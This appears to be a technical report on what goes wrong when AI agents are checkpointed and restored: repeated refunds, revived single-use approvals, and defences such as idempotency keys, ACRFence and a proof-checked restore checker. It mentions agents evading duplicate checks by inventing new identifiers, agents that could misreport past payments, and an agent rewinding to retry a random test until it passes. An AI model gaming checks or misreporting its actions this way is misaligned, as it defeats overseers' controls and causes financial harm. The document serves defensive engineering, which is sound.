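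Payment services can guard against repeats with an idempotency key, a unique reference that the caller attaches to a request. If another request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored result instead of paying again. An ordinary program creates the key once, saves it and sends it with every retry. N's model writes the key itself. It hadn't yet written one for customer 118 at 14:14, so it writes a new one after the restore.

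| | 14:18 | After the restore |
|---|---|---|
| Customer and amount | 118, $20 | 118, $20 |
| Reference | N-7f3a | N-c21e |
| Note to the customer | "Refund for your plan change" | "Price plan refund" |
| Provider's response | Pays | Pays, because the reference is new |

A key computed from the whole request would fail too, because the note has changed. Wang and colleagues list such regenerated requests as one way agents differ from conventional software. N's $20 limit doesn't help either, because each refund is within it.

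If the harness saves a checkpoint after every refund, a crash between the refund and the save could cause it to repeat the refund after a restore. If it saves first, a crash leaves a record of a refund that never happened. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, tested both orders on 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and caused a failure between the two operations each time. Acting first led to a repeated or skipped action in 90 workflows, and saving first did so in 93. Changing the order therefore doesn't solve the problem, though the tests didn't measure how often crashes happen between the two operations in ordinary use.

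Wu and colleagues also ran 347 benchmark tasks on each of five systems that save and restore agents, for 1,735 runs in total. In 40 runs (2.3%), the agent had lost its record of a lasting outside effect after being returned to a randomly chosen checkpoint. They attribute the low figure to how few of the tasks used outside services. An agent like N, which mostly sends emails and makes payments, would be at much greater risk of this loss.

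A lost record can also cause harm when no action is repeated. If O obtains a payment token for N and a restore removes the token's identifier from O's context, the token remains active but O has no record that the token needs revoking. Wu and colleagues call this an orphaned effect.

### Permissions that come back

Suppose the manager approves one extra refund of $50 for customer 118, and N receives a single-use token for it at 14:13. N uses the token at 14:17. After the restore, N has the token again and no record of having used it.

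If the payment provider checks only the token's signature and expiry time, it will accept the token again. A list of used tokens would prevent this. Tying the token to customer 118 and $50 stops N from using it to pay somebody else, but not from paying 118 twice, so the company needs both protections.

*ACRFence* (Zheng et al., March 2026) describes a worse case, in which somebody deliberately restores an agent. A manager approves the deletion of one customer's data. After the restore revives that approval, an employee uses it to have another customer's data deleted. An auditor has to compare the approvals with the deletions to find the second customer, because nothing looks wrong in the approvals alone.

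The list of used tokens also has to survive the restore. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report about HashiCorp Vault, software that stores passwords and access tokens, in which a single-use token reappeared after somebody restored Vault's database from a snapshot. The same could happen to the billing company if it kept its record of used approvals in the customer database and then restored that database from C-9.

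Some revived permissions are out of date even though nobody has used them. If customer 305 opts out of emails at 14:25, N's restored context from 14:14 still lists her as a recipient. Wu and colleagues found mismatches between restored state and the outside world in 198 of their 1,735 runs (11%). They found no general mechanism for rechecking such outside facts after a restore in any of the twelve systems they examined.

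### Tests and user reports

Zheng and colleagues call the repeated payment Action Replay and the revived permission Authority Resurrection. They tested both in Claude Code, using its own restore function and Qwen3-32B as the model. The agent worked with a simulated bank, cloud provider and approval service, and the bank rejected repeated reference numbers. Each checkpoint came after the agent verified the job and before it took the irreversible action.

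All ten runs with a restore produced a duplicate, and none of the ten runs without a restore did. The agent reused an approval in both trials where the approval service checked only signatures, but the service rejected every attempt at reuse when it kept a record of used approvals.

The comparison is good evidence that the restore caused the duplicates, but ten runs with one model don't show that a restore always causes them. The true rate could be as low as about 70%. The test also can't separate the effect of forgetting the payment from that of inventing a new reference, because the harness never supplied a reference. The approval result comes from only two trials, which would normally be far too few, but it depends more on what the service checks than on the model.

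The same paper surveys user reports, documentation and security notices for twelve agent frameworks. It finds that none of the frameworks guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once. The table groups the reports by what triggered the problem.

| Circumstance | Reported problem |
|---|---|
| Resuming, rewinding or undoing | LangGraph runs tools again; Google ADK leaves outside services unchanged; Cursor reverts the work of unrelated agents |
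| An approval, a retry or a repeated incoming message | Claude Code runs a tool again; n8n repeats charges; OpenClaw processes the message twice |
| Another cause, or none given | CrewAI runs a whole job twice and resends emails; AutoGen runs the first step twice; OpenAI Agents and Vercel AI repeat tool calls; OpenHands repeats commits; LiveKit runs tools twice when it prepares a reply early |

Only the first row clearly concerns restores, and the Cursor fault there isn't a repeated action. So the survey is better evidence that agents often repeat tool calls than that restores are usually the cause. It also doesn't measure frequency, since a popular framework will attract more complaints. In the best-documented case, LangGraph, a maintainer confirmed that tools run again and said the design makes this hard to fix.

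### Replay or fork

The defence that Zheng and colleagues propose, also called ACRFence, sits between the agent and its tools. It logs every irreversible call with its arguments and the branch of work it belongs to. After a restore, a language model compares each new call with the log, and the outcome depends on what it finds:

- If the call has the same purpose as a logged one, ACRFence returns the recorded response without running the call. This is a replay.
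- If the purpose differs, ACRFence blocks the call and shows the agent the earlier entry. The agent can continue only through an explicit fork, a new branch with its own identifier.
- If the call would reuse a spent credential, ACRFence tells the agent before the call goes out.

N's new refund for customer 118 differs from the old one only in its reference and note, so N would get the original receipt and continue. But the restored N will also write again to the customers who received the 60 emails quoting $39. The new emails will quote $29, and the company wants that correction to go out. Under ACRFence, the new price makes each email a different action, so it needs a fork, and the trail then shows that N deliberately sent a second email.

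Zheng and colleagues tested the failures but not the defence, which they hadn't implemented. They chose a model for the comparison so that nobody would have to write rules for each tool. But they acknowledge that a model could mistake two separate refunds for one or be misled by an attacker. A company that has avoided relying on N's judgement would now rely on another model's. For refunds from a fixed list, ordinary software can compare the payment reference and amount more reliably than a model can.

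The paper also does not specify how ACRFence chooses which logged entry to compare with a new call. The restored N might first refund a customer it had never refunded before. If ACRFence compared that call with the first refund in the log, it would find a different recipient and block a payment that the company wants.

### Recognising the same refund

An agent can repeat actions even when it hasn't lost its context. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied recorded runs in AppWorld, a simulated collection of shopping, payment, email and other applications. They looked at cases where a block of the agent's code failed after making some changes, and the agent then rewrote the code and carried on. In 30 of 143 such cases, the recovery caused harm that remained at the end of the run. Weighting the cases to represent all the recorded failures gives a rate of about 25%,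 with a plausible range of 16% to 34%. Twenty of the 30 harmful recoveries duplicated something. The others deleted the user's data or made a wrong new change, such as ordering a product nobody had asked for.

Trofimov and Novikov then examined two ways of recognising a repeat. In a trial of 17 cases, one small model had to label each operation with an identifier. Six recoveries were harmful without identifiers, five when the software enforced them, and seven when it also rejected every change made without one. The model usually failed to reuse its own identifiers. In another test, the researchers set the identifiers for the failed code in advance. The software caught three repeats, but the model got around all three by choosing a new identifier.

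Comparing the content of the calls worked better. It would have matched every harmful change in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries. But it would also have matched changes that the task required in 30 cases, most of which were harmless. For example, after emptying a shopping cart, an agent may have to add the same product again. Most of the evidence comes from shopping tasks and older models (only nine of the 200 sampled cases used models from 2026), so the evidence is a better guide to how matching fails than to how often current agents cause harm.

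In the billing change, a key made from the customer and the amount would stop the duplicate refund, but it would also block a separate $20 payment that the company owed customer 118 for a faulty bill. The trusted runtime can avoid this by building the key from N's delegation number, say D-19, and the customer's line on the approved refund list. The restored N has to keep D-19 and use a separate number for the attempt. If it started under a new delegation number, every key would change and the provider would pay the same refunds again.

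The provider also has to honour the key. In the fault-injection tests in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026), configurations with stable identifiers and a service that checked them repeated no effects. But suppressing duplicates didn't show whether an unanswered request had succeeded. To find out, the runtime needed a record written before sending the request and a way to query the service afterwards.

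Checking the service's records isn't enough to prevent a repeated action unless requests carry an idempotency key. A refund request may still be on its way when the runtime checks the provider's list and finds nothing. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* points out that if the runtime then sends a new request, both may go through. If both requests carry the same key, the provider pays the refund only once, whichever arrives first.

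### Checking a whole job before a restore

Refunds are simple to match because none of them depends on another. When the steps of a job depend on each other, the runtime also has to work out whether the job can still finish properly after a restore. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng et al., August 2026) presents a checker for this problem and illustrates it with an agent that buys one laptop for a school.

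The agent reserves the budget and saves a checkpoint. The school approves one purchase, and the agent chooses supplier R and gets authorization to pay. It then asks to return to the checkpoint to compare supplier L. The restored workspace contains no record of the approval or the payment. A runtime that checked only the workspace might ask the school to approve the purchase again, or let the agent pay L as well.

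The checker relies instead on the execution record, which the agent can't change and which holds:

- the steps of the job and the results that must remain possible
- which tool calls refer to the same action
- what the runtime has already authorized and how far the calls have got
- which rules apply to a call that overlaps with the restore

The agent may name the operation and checkpoint it wants, but the checker ignores the agent's account of what has happened. That account could omit the payment to R, through forgetting or dishonesty, and make a payment to L look permissible.

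The check has four steps:

1. The runtime lists every order of calls that would complete the job after the restore.
2. It removes the orders that break the school's policy.
3. It removes any order that passes through a point where a required result is still open but has no permitted way to finish.
4. It repeats step 3 until nothing more drops out, because each removal can leave another result without a way to finish.

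If any orders remain, the checker accepts the restore and the runtime allows exactly those orders. If none remain, it rejects the restore and supplies a proof that other software can verify. The checker returns "invalid" for a malformed request, such as one that names a nonexistent checkpoint.

Before any payment, the agent may split its work into a branch for L and a branch for R. The checker accepts the split because either purchase can still finish, but the runtime allows only one of the two payments. After the payment to R, every route through L needs another payment, which the policy forbids, so the checker rejects a restore that keeps L as a required result. The checker can't drop L to make the restore pass, because only the school can remove a required result. Repeating an approval call does no harm, because the runtime reuses the school's earlier approval of the same action.

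A complete list of calls and authorizations isn't enough if the links between them are missing. Suppose the record contains a call to approve a purchase, an existing approval and a restored call with the same wording. The runtime should reuse the approval if both calls concern the same purchase. Otherwise, the restored call needs a new approval, which the policy may forbid. Zheng and colleagues prove that two records can contain identical calls, actions and authorizations and still require opposite answers. Trofimov and Novikov found the same problem with repeated shopping-cart changes, where the wording of the calls also wasn't enough to decide. For N, the link is the line on the refund list that each payment settles.

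An accepted restore can also become unsafe while the runtime prepares it. If another call goes through in the meantime, the runtime has to discard its decision to accept the restore and check again. It then switches to the new rules in a single step, so that each call runs entirely under the old rules or entirely under the new ones.

### What the proof covers

The central theorem is that the checker accepts a restore, fork or merge exactly when a safe way to carry it out exists. Zheng and colleagues used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify the core of this theorem for jobs with a finite set of calls in fixed orders. The Lean proofs also cover sequences of later calls and the switch between rules. Zheng and colleagues give conventional written proofs for the result about missing links and the extension to steps that can run in any order.

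All 19 tests written for the paper passed. Accepted cases with 2 to 128 possible results took between 0.11 and 53 milliseconds. These tests concern the checker itself and don't show how well it works with agents on real jobs.

The checker could be too slow for the billing change because it lists possible orders one by one. Its largest test of steps without a fixed order had 720 possible orders, the same number as six refunds. Thirty refunds have more than 10³². The company would have to fix the order of the refunds or check each one separately.

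The guarantee also assumes that every tool call passes through the trusted runtime and that nobody tampers with the record. The company has to register the possible calls in advance, although it can add more later. Outside services must either recognise repeated requests or answer queries about earlier ones. The checker can prevent a second authorization for the same refund, but it needs the provider's help if the network delivers one authorized request twice.

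### What has to survive a restore

The company can restore M's context, N's context and the customer table, but it must never roll back certain other records with them. If the audit trail were stored in the customer database, restoring C-9 would erase every entry after 13:58, including the evidence for the restore. The same applies to the list of used approvals, withdrawn permissions, the keys of past refunds and the count of retries. All of these records belong in a separate store that the agents can't change with their credentials and that the restore function doesn't touch.

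A spending total belongs there too, but it can't replace recognising duplicates. Suppose N may refund at most $8,000. It refunds 70 customers $20 each, and the restore removes 30 of those refunds from its context. N then works through the remaining 360 names on its list. If the total survives the restore, N reaches the limit after 330 of them, and if it pays the same 30 customers again, 30 others get nothing. If the restore also resets the total, N spends $8,600.

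The restore needs an entry of its own. Otherwise an auditor who reads N's restored context will find one refund for customer 118 where the provider lists two, with nothing to explain the difference. The entry for N might look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Rollback | R-1, for N under D-19 |
| Requested by | The trusted runtime, after the price check failed |
| Change | N's context at 14:30 replaced with the one from 14:14 |
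| Saved copy | N's context at 14:30, for the investigation |
| Effects still in place | 30 refunds of $20, one refund of $50, 60 emails |
| Permissions used since 14:14 | The approval for $50 |
| New instance | N, attempt 2, with a new login |

As with other actions, the runtime should write this entry first and add the result afterwards. It also has to block the old instance of N before the restore. Otherwise, both instances could issue refunds at the same time.

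An agent's request for a restore needs the same checks as a request for a payment. The runtime must check whether the agent is allowed to request one, which effects have occurred since the checkpoint, and whether any calls are still unanswered. It can then refuse the request, or restore the agent and supply the receipts for every effect that remains in place.

The runtime should also limit how many times an agent can restore. Wu and colleagues warn that an agent can return to the point before a test with random results and repeat it until it passes. If the test catches a faulty job 80% of the time, the job has a 20% chance of passing on a single attempt but a 49% chance of passing at least once in three. The runtime should therefore keep failed results outside the restored state and count them when deciding whether to accept the work.
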